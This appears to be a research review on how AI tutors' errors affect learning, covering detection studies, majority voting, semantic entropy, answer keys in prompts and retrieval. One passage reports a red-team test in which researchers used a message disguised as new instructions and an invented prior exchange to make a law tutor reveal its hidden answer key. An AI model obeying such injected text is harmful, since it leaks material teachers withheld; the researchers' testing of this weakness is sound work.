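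The second test also came at the end of the lesson, when learners who had rejected a wrong rule could probably still remember why. Weeks later, they might find the rule familiar but no longer remember why they rejected it. Steinbach and colleagues list long-term effects as a question for future research.

The most important limit in applying the trial to real tutoring is that the errors were constant. A tutor that is wrong every time is easy to spot, and learners can decide once to ignore it. When half the messages are right, learners have to judge each one. That could explain why the half-wrong group showed no significant gain, but so could chance, because a modest gain can easily miss significance with about 63 people in a group. The trial is therefore better evidence that people can learn despite obviously bad feedback than that occasional errors are harmless.

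### Examples that learners know are wrong

A better-established way to teach with mistakes is to tell students that a solution is wrong and have them repair it. In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) tried this with 208 middle-school students learning decimals. One group had to find, explain and correct a fictional student's errors, which the researchers had based on common misconceptions. The other group solved equivalent problems and received feedback.

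The two groups did about equally well on a test straight after the lessons, but the group that had corrected errors did better on a later test. A test at the end of a lesson can therefore miss delayed benefits as well as delayed harms. According to the Learning Scientists' summary of the experiment, *Learning Math from Errors*, the method helped students of varying ability. Students who used it also judged their test performance more accurately, though they liked the lesson less than the other group did.

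Later results are mixed. *More confusion and frustration, better learning* (2019) links wrong examples to both effects, so the confusion in Steinbach and colleagues' trial is less surprising. But confusion can accompany learning without causing it. Vorobeva, Douglas and Muldner (2020), in *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning from an online fraction tutor*, found no benefit from adding wrong examples to undergraduates' practice with fractions.

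The students in Adams and colleagues' experiment knew that every example contained an error, and their task was to find it. The errors were ones that students really make, so a teacher had reason to choose them. A tutor's hallucination, by contrast, isn't labeled as an error, may have nothing to do with the student's own misconceptions, and appears in a message the student expects to be true. At most, the research on wrong examples supports part of Steinbach and colleagues' explanation, that students can learn something from working on an error they know about.

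Some lessons plant hallucinations to teach children about chatbots. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a system in which children write the instructions for their own chatbot. If a model judge rates the instructions as vague or incoherent, the system rewrites the chatbot's replies to be fluent but wrong, without any sign to the children. The errors stop when the instructions improve. The system exposes children to convincing errors, but they might also conclude that clear instructions prevent hallucinations, which is not true of real tutors.

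### How visible the error is

A student whose mistake is marked correct has no reason to look again, unlike a student whose correct answer is marked wrong. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of feedback in statistics, cites earlier research in which students had more difficulty detecting when feedback had marked a mistake as correct, and learned less because of it.

In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), in which computer science students worked with tutors, one student had to describe what a piece of code did. The student wrote that it copied a list and kept only the text strings, but the code actually left the strings out. The AI tutor accepted the description, and the student realised the mistake only when the tutor went on to show model answers. Without those answers, the student might have left the session believing the code did the opposite of what it did.

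Visibility also depends on how often the tutor is wrong. Suppose a learner checks one message in ten, at random, and finds the error whenever there is one. If a share *q* of the messages is wrong, the chance that the learner discovers at least one error in twelve messages is

1 − (1 − 0.1 × *q*)¹².

A learner's chance of finding at least one error in the twelve messages is 72% when all the feedback is wrong and 46% when half of it is. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found errors in 6.99% of 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4, an older model, wrote for a statistics course. At that rate, the chance falls to 8%, although the twelve messages would contain an average of 0.84 errors. A learner with a fairly accurate tutor can therefore read errors for weeks without finding any, and each correct message gives the learner more reason to stop checking.

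Better models make fewer errors, so learners get less practice catching them and have more reason to trust the tutor. The total harm should still fall as long as the error rate falls faster than learners' carelessness grows. Both 2025 experiments used higher error rates than those of current tutors, so they don't show whether this happens.

### What the learner already knows

In *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues measured how a pupil's own answer affects their ability to spot a tutor's mistake. In 2023, they took Pepper, a humanoid robot, to a primary school in Hatfield, England, where it read GPT-3.5's answers aloud to 77 pupils aged about 7 to 11. GPT-3.5, now long obsolete, had made mistakes on 13 of 29 questions from the Year 3 curriculum (ages 7 and 8). Each session used ten questions that the model had answered correctly and ten where its answer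 or explanation was faulty.

The pupils wrote down their own answer to each question before they heard the robot's, then rated the robot's answer on a row of five faces, from wrong to right. The table counts the two faces at the "wrong" end as a rejection and leaves out answers that were only partly right.

| Pupil's own answer | Robot's wrong answers rejected | Robot's right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
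| Right | 176 of 217 (81%) | 22 of 533 (4%) |
| Wrong | 156 of 243 (64%) | 108 of 248 (44%) |
| All | 332 of 460 (72%) | 130 of 781 (17%) |

Pupils who had answered incorrectly themselves rejected 64% of the robot's wrong answers, but also 44% of its right ones. That is a gap of only 20 points, compared with 77 points among pupils who had answered correctly. Many pupils were probably comparing the robot's answer with their own and rejecting it if the two differed. This works well when the pupil is right, but a pupil who is wrong will reject correct answers and accept an incorrect one if the tutor makes the same mistake.

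Comparing the robot's answer with their own also does little to help pupils spot a faulty explanation. Five of the 13 flawed responses were partly right, and four of these had a correct answer but a wrong explanation. When pupils had answered such questions correctly themselves, they rated the robot as right in 109 of 177 cases (62%) and as wrong in only 32. Researchers can miss the same kind of error when they mark only a tutor's final answers.

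The overall detection rate of 72% is far higher than the 15% in the statistics experiment, but the tasks were very different. Helal and colleagues asked pupils to judge every answer, whereas Li and colleagues left people to raise problems while they were trying to learn. About half of the robot's responses were flawed, and the robot apologised and read out the correction after each one, so the pupils soon had reason to be suspicious. They also sat in groups of up to 20 and may have influenced each other. The experiment did not measure what the pupils learned.

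Age made no significant difference, perhaps because all three year groups answered Year 3 questions. Girls and boys rejected the robot's wrong answers about equally often (72% and 73%), but boys also rejected more of its right answers (22%, compared with 10% for girls). These results show no sign that girls were easier to mislead, but Helal and colleagues did not study lost marks, the subject of Li and colleagues' finding about women.

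University students also rely heavily on their own judgement. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, 63 computer engineering students were asked how they identify hallucinations. Of the 96 useful comments, 54% described judging the reply itself. Students looked for answers that seemed illogical or unexpected, explanations that were too long or too general, and claims without sources. Two students wrote that they could not identify hallucinations at all.

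The other 46% of comments described some kind of verification. Seven in ten of these mentioned an outside check, such as reading the professor's slides or running the code. The rest relied on the same model, for example by asking it for a source or how confident it was. Outside checks thus appear in about a third of the useful comments. The comments came from senior students describing their own habits, and they may check less when facing a deadline than they report in a survey. In Li and colleagues' experiment, participants already had a textbook and a search engine, but still didn't report most errors.

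A student who has already studied confidence intervals may find the claim about 95% of the data illogical, but a beginner would take it as the definition. This helps explain how the two 2025 experiments could both be right, since the statistics beginners could have caught the errors only if they already knew what they were trying to learn. The mathematics learners may have known enough to notice a problem, at least when there was an error every time.

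### Whether the learner can still find the right answer

Noticing an error helps only if the learner can then work out what is true. If a tutor solves 2*x* + 1 = 9 and gets *x* = 3, a student can put 3 back into the equation, get 7, and find that 4 works. A student who doubts the false statement about confidence intervals can't check it this way and has to find the right definition somewhere else and understand it.

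The mathematics trial may also have made such repairs easier. If its platform marked each entry by fixed rules, as a rule-based tutor does, learners who followed a bad hint would soon have found out and could have tried something else. The false feedback would then have slowed and confused them, as it did, without leaving them with a wrong answer. In the statistics experiment, learners had to check the textbook or search online to find the right answer, and few seem to have thought this necessary.

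*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) compared several kinds of accurate feedback, including the correct answer alone and the correct answer with a prewritten explanation. The explanation did not reliably improve learning, although participants rated explanations as more effective. Adding a personalised explanation to the prewritten one did not measurably help either. The paper suggests that beginners may not be equipped to follow a detailed explanation.

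If a true explanation adds little once learners have the right answer, a false one may also do little harm, because some learners hardly use explanations. This would help explain why the always-wrong group improved, provided its members could find the right answers. But a false explanation can still teach a bad method to learners who would not have picked up a good one from a true explanation. A student who skims a correct account of fractions may still remember a false trick as simple as crossing out matching digits.

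A trial could distinguish between these possibilities by giving every learner one wrong explanation in twelve, showing only half the learners the correct answers, and testing everyone on new problems a month later. If the wrong explanations harmed only the learners who never saw the answers, a verified answer beside each explanation would give students much of the protection they need. If they harmed both groups, the tutor would have to get the explanation right as well.

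## Generated algebra hints: taking the majority of several answers

Voting is one of the simplest ways to reduce a tutor's errors, because it needs no answer key, textbook or second program. The developer asks the model the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) tested this on hints for mathematics problems. Voting removed nearly all the wrong answers in algebra, but more than one in ten answers in statistics were still wrong.

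### Ten solutions to each problem

Pardos and Bhandari gave ChatGPT the text of each problem and used its worked solution as a hint. They used the version of December 15, 2022, which ran on GPT-3.5, so the error rates are for an old model. They took the problems from OATutor, an open-source tutoring program that already had hints written by human tutors, and left out problems that needed a diagram because ChatGPT could not yet read images.

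The researchers generated ten solutions to each problem. Six undergraduates each grouped the solutions by final answer and took the largest group, breaking ties at random. If that group's answer was wrong, the problem counted as an error. The broadcaster KQED describes one algebra problem that ChatGPT answered in three different ways. Seven of the ten solutions had the right answer, so the majority vote was correct, but a student shown one solution at random would have had a 30% chance of seeing a wrong answer.

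| Subject | Problems | Single hint wrong | Most common of ten answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 24 | 6 (25%) | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 15 | 7 (47%) | 2% |
| College algebra | 11 | 3 (27%) | 2% |
| Statistics | 24 | 7 (29%) | 13% |

These rows add up to 74 problems and 23 wrong hints, but the paper's text gives 75 and 24, or 32%. In the rows of 15 and 11 problems, an error rate of 2% is less than one problem, which is possible because the figures average the counts of six raters, who agreed closely but not perfectly.

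Every hint that failed had both a wrong answer and wrong working, so checking the final answers would have caught all of them. The same check would have missed many errors in the algebra conversations, because they were followed by a right answer.

In statistics, 13% of the 24 problems is about three. Pardos and Bhandari do not explain why voting worked less well there, but it may be because the problems were about independent and mutually exclusive events. Wrong solutions to an equation can produce many different numbers, but a question about whether two events are independent has only one wrong answer.

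### What learners gained from the hints

Pardos and Bhandari also tested whether ChatGPT's hints helped people learn, but the hints in that test were not chosen by vote. Bhandari checked one hint per problem by hand, and the two researchers dropped every problem whose hint was wrong. The experiment therefore measures the value of correct hints but not the harm from wrong ones.

The researchers recruited 394 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to ChatGPT's hints, human tutors' hints or no hints. Participants took a three-question test, worked through five practice problems and then retook the test. The analysis excludes the 120 people (30%) who did not finish. Similar numbers dropped out of each group, so dropouts probably don't explain the differences between groups.

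| Hints | Learners | Score before | Score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 55.2% | 57.0% | 1.9 |
| Human tutors | 86 | 53.5% | 65.1% | 11.6 |
| ChatGPT | 98 | 43.5% | 60.5% | 17.0 |

The ChatGPT group gained significantly more than the group without hints (p = 0.011), but the human-hint group did not (p = 0.087). The gains of the two hint groups did not differ significantly. The paper's title calls them equivalent, but a study with groups of this size can miss a modest difference. The ChatGPT group also started about ten points lower, partly because more of its members were assigned college algebra, the hardest subject, so it had more room to improve.

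People without hints could still see whether their entries were right and could ask for the correct answer, so the result is some evidence that a correct worked solution helps more than a correct answer alone, at least when people answer familiar questions a few minutes later.

### Why the most common answer is often right

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They reasoned that a problem often has several valid routes to its one right answer, while faulty routes tend to produce different answers. In one of their examples, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. Google's PaLM model first answered that he rode 40 miles between the stops. Two further samples reached the right answer, 25, one by subtracting 20 and 15 from 60 and the other by placing the second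 stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. With 40 samples per problem, voting raised PaLM's score on a set of school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

The mathematics goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems*, it covers majority votes between two options and assumes that voters are competent and independent. Under those assumptions, larger groups are more likely to be right. If a model is right with probability *p* and each sample is independent, the chance that at least six of eleven samples are right is

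Σ C(11, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 6 to *k* = 11.

Here C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* samples are right. With two possible answers, if a model is right 70% of the time, the majority answer is right 92% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, the majority answer is right only 25% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, with enough samples, the vote goes to whichever answer the model is most likely to give. If the model has a 40% chance of giving the right answer, that answer will win against six wrong answers with a 10% chance each, but lose to a single wrong answer with a 45% chance.

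The effect of voting therefore depends on the model's accuracy on each problem. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are wrong. If it has a 30% chance of error on every problem, voting will remove nearly all the errors. But if it is always wrong on three problems out of ten and always right on the rest, voting will remove none.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of ρ, the average correlation between errors. By its formula, *N* samples are worth only

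*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. If ρ is 0.3, eight samples are worth 2.6 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. An obvious remedy is to tell the model to use a different strategy for each sample, but this did not work in the paper's experiments on competition mathematics.

Voting can raise average accuracy while making results worse on many questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 samples from two small models for each of 198 graduate-level science questions. With one model, Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. The average still rose because large gains on a few questions outweighed the losses. These questions were very hard for the models, so voting should do less harm in school algebra.

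### The same wrong answer a hundred times

Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, document repeated errors in a newer model. At Duke University, they gave GPT-5.1 questions from two standard introductory physics tests, 100 times each. The model had to read each question from a screenshot and answer with only a letter, with no working.

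| | Mechanics | Electricity and magnetism |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20 | 26 |
| Right answers | 1,525 of 2,000 (76%) | 1,485 of 2,600 (57%) |
| Questions always answered correctly | 11 | 11 |
| Questions never answered correctly | 3 | 2 |

On two mechanics questions, GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option all 100 times. On one electricity question, it chose one wrong option 87 times and never chose the right one.

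Deutsch and Oca did not test voting, but their figures show that it could have helped only a little in mechanics. GPT-5.1 was right at least 98 times out of 100 on 14 questions, never right on three, and right 44% of the time on average on the other three. A majority vote over all 100 answers would have scored between 14 and 17 out of 20, or 70% to 85%. Single answers were right about 76% of the time, so voting could have raised accuracy by at most 9 points and could have lowered it by as much as 6.

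GPT-5.1 might do better with typed questions and space to work. Tufino et al. (2026) report that GPT-4, a much older model, scored over 80% on the same mechanics test in earlier research. They also cite Wheeler and Scherr's observation that a chatbot's wrong answers often matched common student misconceptions. Such errors are especially problematic for a tutor because a model may repeat them in every sample and the student may already believe them.

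Deutsch and Oca then asked 38 engineering students to judge four of GPT-5.1's solutions, each with an answer and a brief reason. Two were correct. The other two were wrong and came from questions on which the model had chosen the same wrong option in most trials, so voting would have kept both errors. The students rejected the wrong solutions in 70 of 76 judgments (92%), but also rejected the correct ones in 16 of 76 (21%). One sentence in the paper says the students were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones, but by these counts they were better at rejecting wrong ones.

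The more often students used AI, the less accurately they judged the solutions (a correlation of −0.36). Deutsch and Oca describe this as poorer detection of hallucinations, but the score covers all four solutions, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct ones. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that frequent users miss more errors. The students had also taken a relevant course and knew they were meant to judge the solutions, whereas people studying freely with the statistics chatbot reported only about 15% of its errors.

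### Disagreement as a warning

Even when a vote does not produce the right answer, disagreement among the samples can show that the model is unreliable on that question. A tutor could then decline to answer or refer the student to a teacher. To compare written answers, however, a program has to recognise that "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers that imply each other. They then measured the spread between groups. In its simplest form, the measure is

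−Σ *q* × ln *q*,

where *q* is the share of the samples in each group. It equals 0 if ten samples all agree, 0.61 if they split seven to three, and 2.30 if all ten differ. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method had an average score of 0.79. This is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

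The method misses errors that a model makes consistently, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested it on errors that a model repeated in all 15 additional samples. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, its score was 0.88 for errors that varied between samples but 0.46 for repeated errors, which is slightly worse than guessing. In the same study, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so disagreement between samples may reveal a smaller share of the remaining errors as models improve.

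Strong agreement can also be misleading on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions. In 77% of the sets from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, at least 80% of the answers agreed, but the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. The size of a majority can't show which side is right either. Goodin and Estlund, in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, point out that a 60–40 vote is consistent with voters being right either 60% or 40% of the time.

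Asking a second model can expose some repeated errors, although the two models' errors are not fully independent. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. But Ding found signs that GPT and Claude models shared wrong answers on multiple-choice questions more often than chance would predict.

### What agreement shows about the steps

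Voting only works when a program can count the answers. It suits hints written in advance, or a tutor that solves the problem before it replies, but not a question such as "What could you do to both sides?", which a tutor can word in many good ways.

Even when the majority answer is right, the solution the tutor shows may contain false statements. In an example from Wang and colleagues, PaLM correctly answered that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but one of its explanations compared the city with Albany, New York, using slightly wrong population figures.

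Some right answers do not follow from the working. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that gets *x* = −827 from a completely wrong equation, then immediately gives the right answer, *x* = 73. A majority vote on final answers would count this solution the same as a sound one. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 solutions with right answers (6.6%) scored low on a measure that covers only the reasoning steps.

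A tutoring program could instead check a worked solution step by step. Farquhar and colleagues did something similar with longer texts. They split each text into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and then sampled new answers to those questions. They tested this on 150 claims from short biographies. If one line of a worked solution expands (*x* + 3)² as *x*² + 9, the program could ask for the expansion several times and flag the line if the answers differ from it. This would catch an occasional slip, but not a false rule that the model applies every time.

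Agreement is even weaker evidence about how the model reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by one method and described another. If it gave the same description ten times, that would show that the description is consistent, but not that it is accurate.

### What reasoning models have changed

Reasoning models make fewer errors, so majority voting has fewer errors to correct. In *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics*, Bralin and Rebello (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to generate five solutions to each of 408 textbook problems. The model solved 94% of the problems.

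*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) isolated the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in two Qwen3 models. Each model answered every problem in five test sets eight times. On average, the share of problems that a model got right less than half the time fell from 36.9% without reasoning to 13.6% with it.

The errors that remained were more alike. Althoubi measured this by the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If *n* answers are wrong and *nₐ* of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, that chance is

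Σ *nₐ*(*nₐ* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

If three wrong answers are 12 and a fourth is 15, the chance that two of them picked at random match is 0.5. With reasoning on, this chance rose in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on a set of competition-style mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

These two effects roughly cancelled out. On those mathematics problems, taking the majority of eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors from both reasoning and non-reasoning models. For the reasoning models, this raised accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points and required generating eight times as many solutions. Giving more weight to answers in which a model seemed more confident did not significantly improve on a simple majority vote.

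Althoubi tested small open models, so the exact figures may not apply to the best current tutors. Still, many of the scattered algebra errors that voting removed in 2023 may no longer occur, and the mistakes newer models do make are more likely to recur in every sample. To catch these mistakes, a tutor needs to check answers against something outside the model, such as a verified solution.

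## Tutors supplied with answer keys and textbooks

The simplest way to use a verified solution is to copy it into the model's input along with the problem. The model then has to explain the solution and compare the student's work with it, but doesn't have to solve the problem. A high school in Turkey and a law school in Australia tried this with GPT-4 in late 2023. The Turkish students did much better than classmates without a chatbot on practice problems, but no better on exams. The Australian tutor still made errors in more than a third of its conversations. A textbook can replace a missing answer key, but a program then has to find the right page.

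### High-school mathematics in Turkey

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a randomized trial with nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11. They published it as a 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and in the journal PNAS in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took a closed-book exam with similar problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

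The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. One group had only its notes and textbook. The second also had plain GPT-4, with a prompt containing the current problem and an instruction to tutor the student. The third had a tutor whose prompt also contained teachers' solutions, common mistakes and how to respond to them, and instructions to give hints but never the full solution.

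One problem was to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. The supplied tutor's prompt included the answer, 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0, and four steps to reach it. It also included a possible student mistake, taking the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3. If the student had made no progress, the tutor was to ask about the slopes of parallel lines.

Bastani and colleagues measured the plain model's accuracy by sending it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. GPT-4 answered correctly 51% of the time, used a wrong method in 42% of its answers and made an arithmetic mistake in 8%. Nobody counted the errors made by the tutor supplied with solutions. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, wrote that the solutions minimised these errors, but that is an expectation based on the tutor's design.

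| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor with solutions and orders to hint | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Each chatbot group's scores are the textbook group's average plus that chatbot's estimated effect. Plain GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The supplied tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but its users' exam scores did not differ significantly from the textbook group's. Students misjudged these effects. Those with plain GPT-4 did not think they had learned less, and those with the supplied tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

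### Separating the solutions from the withheld answers

The tutor supplied with solutions differed from plain GPT-4 both in having them and in withholding them from students. To separate the two effects cleanly, the trial would have needed one chatbot that had the solutions and gave them to students, and another that gave hints without having the solutions.

The best available evidence is a regression that relates students' scores on each problem to how often plain GPT-4 got that problem wrong. Its coefficients give the estimated difference in scores from the textbook group, in percentage points, for problems GPT-4 never got wrong and for problems it always got wrong.

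| | GPT-4 always right | GPT-4's method always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Practice, plain GPT-4 | +36.2 | −8.6 |
| Practice, supplied tutor | +33.7 | +35.9 |
| Exam, plain GPT-4 | −3.5 | −6.4 |
| Exam, supplied tutor | +2.9 | −5.7 |

On problems that plain GPT-4 always solved, both chatbots helped about equally during practice. The tutor supplied with solutions helped more only on problems where plain GPT-4 made mistakes. The correct solutions therefore seem to explain nearly all of its 22-point advantage during practice, and withholding answers did students little harm.

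The exam results suggest that students with plain GPT-4 did worse because they could copy answers, as Bastani and colleagues conclude. The supplied tutor's advantage was about 6 points on problems that GPT-4 always got right and less than 1 point on those where its method was always wrong. If GPT-4's wrong answers had done the damage, the advantage should have been largest on the problems it got wrong. In their messages, students with plain GPT-4 mostly pasted in the question or asked for the answer, while those with the supplied tutor more often asked for help or offered an attempt of their own.

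However, most of the exam estimates are imprecise. The extra effect of wrong methods on exam scores could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 5. The result for arithmetic mistakes, which were much rarer, was also in the opposite direction, as the supplied tutor's exam advantage grew where GPT-4 made more of them.

GPT-4's error rate is out of date, and current models need far less help with school mathematics. If these estimates still held, a plain chatbot that never made a mistake would raise practice scores about as much as the tutor supplied with answers did. Students could still copy from it, so the case for withholding answers from them doesn't weaken as models improve. Giving a model the solution may also help it mark a student's work, though a one-word flag helped more in the training experiments by Petukhova and colleagues.

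### A law tutor with an answer guide

Alimardani and Jane (2025) built SmartTest, a GPT-4 chatbot for a criminal law course at the University of Wollongong, and reported its error counts in *GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All*. Its hidden prompt contained the questions, an answer guide and instructions to lead students towards the answer. Students used it in class in five test cycles, for up to ten minutes each time. The *temperature* in the table controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words.

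| Cycle | Task | Temperature | Conversations | With an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short legal scenario | 0.5 | 39 | 17 (43.6%) |
| 2 | Longer scenario | 1.0 | 43 | 23 (53.5%) |
| 3 | Longer scenario, detailed instructions | 0 | 38 | 15 (39.5%) |
| 4 | Short-answer questions | 0 | 26 | 7 (26.9%) |
| 5 | Questions with answers of a few words | 0 | 32 | 2 (6.3%) |
| All | | | 178 | 64 (36.0%) |

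Alimardani and Jane judged the conversations themselves and defined errors broadly. They counted confusing feedback as an error, and also praise for an incomplete answer, even if SmartTest then gave the full one. They did not count the many times SmartTest revealed part of the answer too early.

The questions, the instructions and the temperature all changed between cycles, so any of them could have contributed to the fall from 53.5% to 6.3%. Simpler answers probably helped most, since the fourth and fifth cycles had the same temperature and a similar format. The last cycle had only 32 conversations, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 21%.

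SmartTest had the answer in its input but still had to judge whether the student's words meant the same thing. Both errors in the fifth cycle came from a question about which aims of sentencing are failing if about half of offenders reoffend within ten years of release. The guide's answer was specific deterrence and rehabilitation. Specific deterrence discourages the offender from reoffending, whereas general deterrence discourages other people. Two students answered "rehabilitation" and then "deterrence". SmartTest replied "Bingo!" and gave the full answer without explaining the difference between the two kinds of deterrence. When other students started with "deterrence", it corrected them or asked them to try again. Alimardani and Jane had tested many replies before the class, but not "rehabilitation" followed by "deterrence".

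In another conversation, a student typed "yay", apparently in response to praise for the previous answer. SmartTest accepted this as the correct answer to a question about how much a guilty plea reduces a sentence.

Other errors came from gaps in the guide. Joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that can make people who plan a crime together liable for it, comes from court decisions in that jurisdiction, not legislation. The guide did not mention this, and when a student named the Crimes Act as the doctrine's source, SmartTest called the answer "a good start". Students also cited valid cases that the guide had left out. Because a case missing from the guide was not necessarily wrong, Alimardani and Jane had to instruct SmartTest to tell students when a case was not in the guide.

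Alimardani and Jane later replayed five of the unsatisfactory conversations with six newer OpenAI models and scored the replies out of 5. On average, GPT-4o scored 2.0 points higher than the original GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 scored 1.9 points higher, but the reasoning model o3-mini scored only 0.1 higher and o1-mini scored 0.7 lower. They write that the original model matched or beat the newer ones on four of the five conversations, but their table shows all six newer models doing better on one of those four. Five conversations are too few to rank the models, which are all now out of date.

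An answer key in the prompt also creates a risk that students will extract it. Alimardani and Jane sent SmartTest a message disguised as new instructions, followed by an invented exchange in which SmartTest had already obeyed them. After several attempts, SmartTest began to answer questions it was supposed to refuse, and then listed every question in its prompt with the correct answer. They got the same result with the newer models. In the Turkish trial, keeping answers from students seems to have protected their exam scores, so a leaked key could undo that benefit.

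### Finding a passage in a textbook

An answer guide takes work to write and covers only the questions its author expected. Alimardani and Jane sometimes revised a prompt more than 20 times before a class. *Retrieval* avoids some of this work by searching a chosen text, such as the course textbook, and adding the passages it finds to the model's input.

The developer first divides the book into passages, perhaps one for each subsection. A separate model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When a student asks a question, the program converts the question in the same way and compares it with every passage. A common measure is cosine similarity,

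(*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| × |*p*|),

where *q* is the question's list, *p* is the passage's, and |*q*| and |*p*| are their lengths as vectors. If each list had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) would have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96 with a passage at (4, 3) and 0 with a passage at (4, −3). The program copies the closest passages into the model's input with the question, and the model writes its reply.

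The passage makes some words in the reply more likely, but nothing forces the model to use it or to read it correctly.

### How closely to follow the book

Levonian and colleagues tested retrieval for middle-school mathematics in *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering* (2023). For each question, they gave GPT-3.5 the closest subsection of a free prealgebra textbook from the publisher OpenStax. The 51 questions came from a discussion board where students ask for help, and included "How do I multiply fractions???????" and "what is monomial".

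GPT-3.5 answered each question under three conditions: without a textbook passage, with a passage and a note that it might be helpful but only if relevant, and, in the strictest condition, with a passage and an instruction to use examples and language from it. Nine educators and designers of educational technology then ranked the replies, considering whether each answered the question and was correct.

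The raters preferred the replies written with the loose instruction. They liked replies written with the strict instruction no more than replies written with no passage, although they could see that the strict instruction kept replies closer to the book. Replies written with the loose instruction were not noticeably closer to the book than replies written without it, so closeness to the book does not explain why the raters liked them. The raters' preferences also don't measure how often the replies were wrong, and students, who might have ranked the replies differently, did not take part.

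The team's field test was much larger but did not use retrieval. Between February and May 2024, 8,168 students held 8,755 conversations with GPT-3.5 in Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp. The conversations were about growth mindset, the idea that ability improves with practice. Most of Rori's users are low-income middle-school students in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda.

The researchers found none of the model's messages objectionable. They also reviewed 40 conversations in which a student wrote something that called for caution or correction but did not trigger the safety filter. GPT-3.5 responded appropriately in 37 and ignored the problem or equivocated in three. The field test is good evidence that a structured chat can stay appropriate for young students at scale, but it did not test whether the tutor's mathematics was correct.

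### When the search finds the wrong passage

In the textbook experiment, annotators judged 71% of the passages to be at least on topic, but only 33% to contain at least a partial answer to the question. The annotators often disagreed, so these figures are rough. The researchers found no significant relationship between a passage's relevance and the raters' rankings, so the experiment does not show that poor matches explain why the strict instruction did not improve the replies.

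Later results show that the search method can affect how often answers contain unsupported claims. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) compares systems that answer legal questions using retrieved passages. On one set of questions, 8.3% of GPT-5's answers contained an unsupported claim when a keyword search chose the passages, compared with 22.0% when an embedding search chose them.

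On a second set, about EU data protection law, only 1.5% of the best system's claims were unsupported, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one such claim. Small error rates add up across the claims in an answer, as they do across the messages in a tutoring conversation.

*TeachMateGPT* (2026) found a similar advantage for keywords in school science. The system writes test questions from a Bangladeshi Class 8 textbook and refuses a request if the passages it finds do not cover the topic well enough.

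| Search method | Requests refused | Coverage of the topic (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 31.3% | 0.618 |
| Keywords only | 18.8% | 0.682 |
| Combined search | 12.5% | 0.724 |
| Combined search, with no coverage check | 0% | 0.649 |

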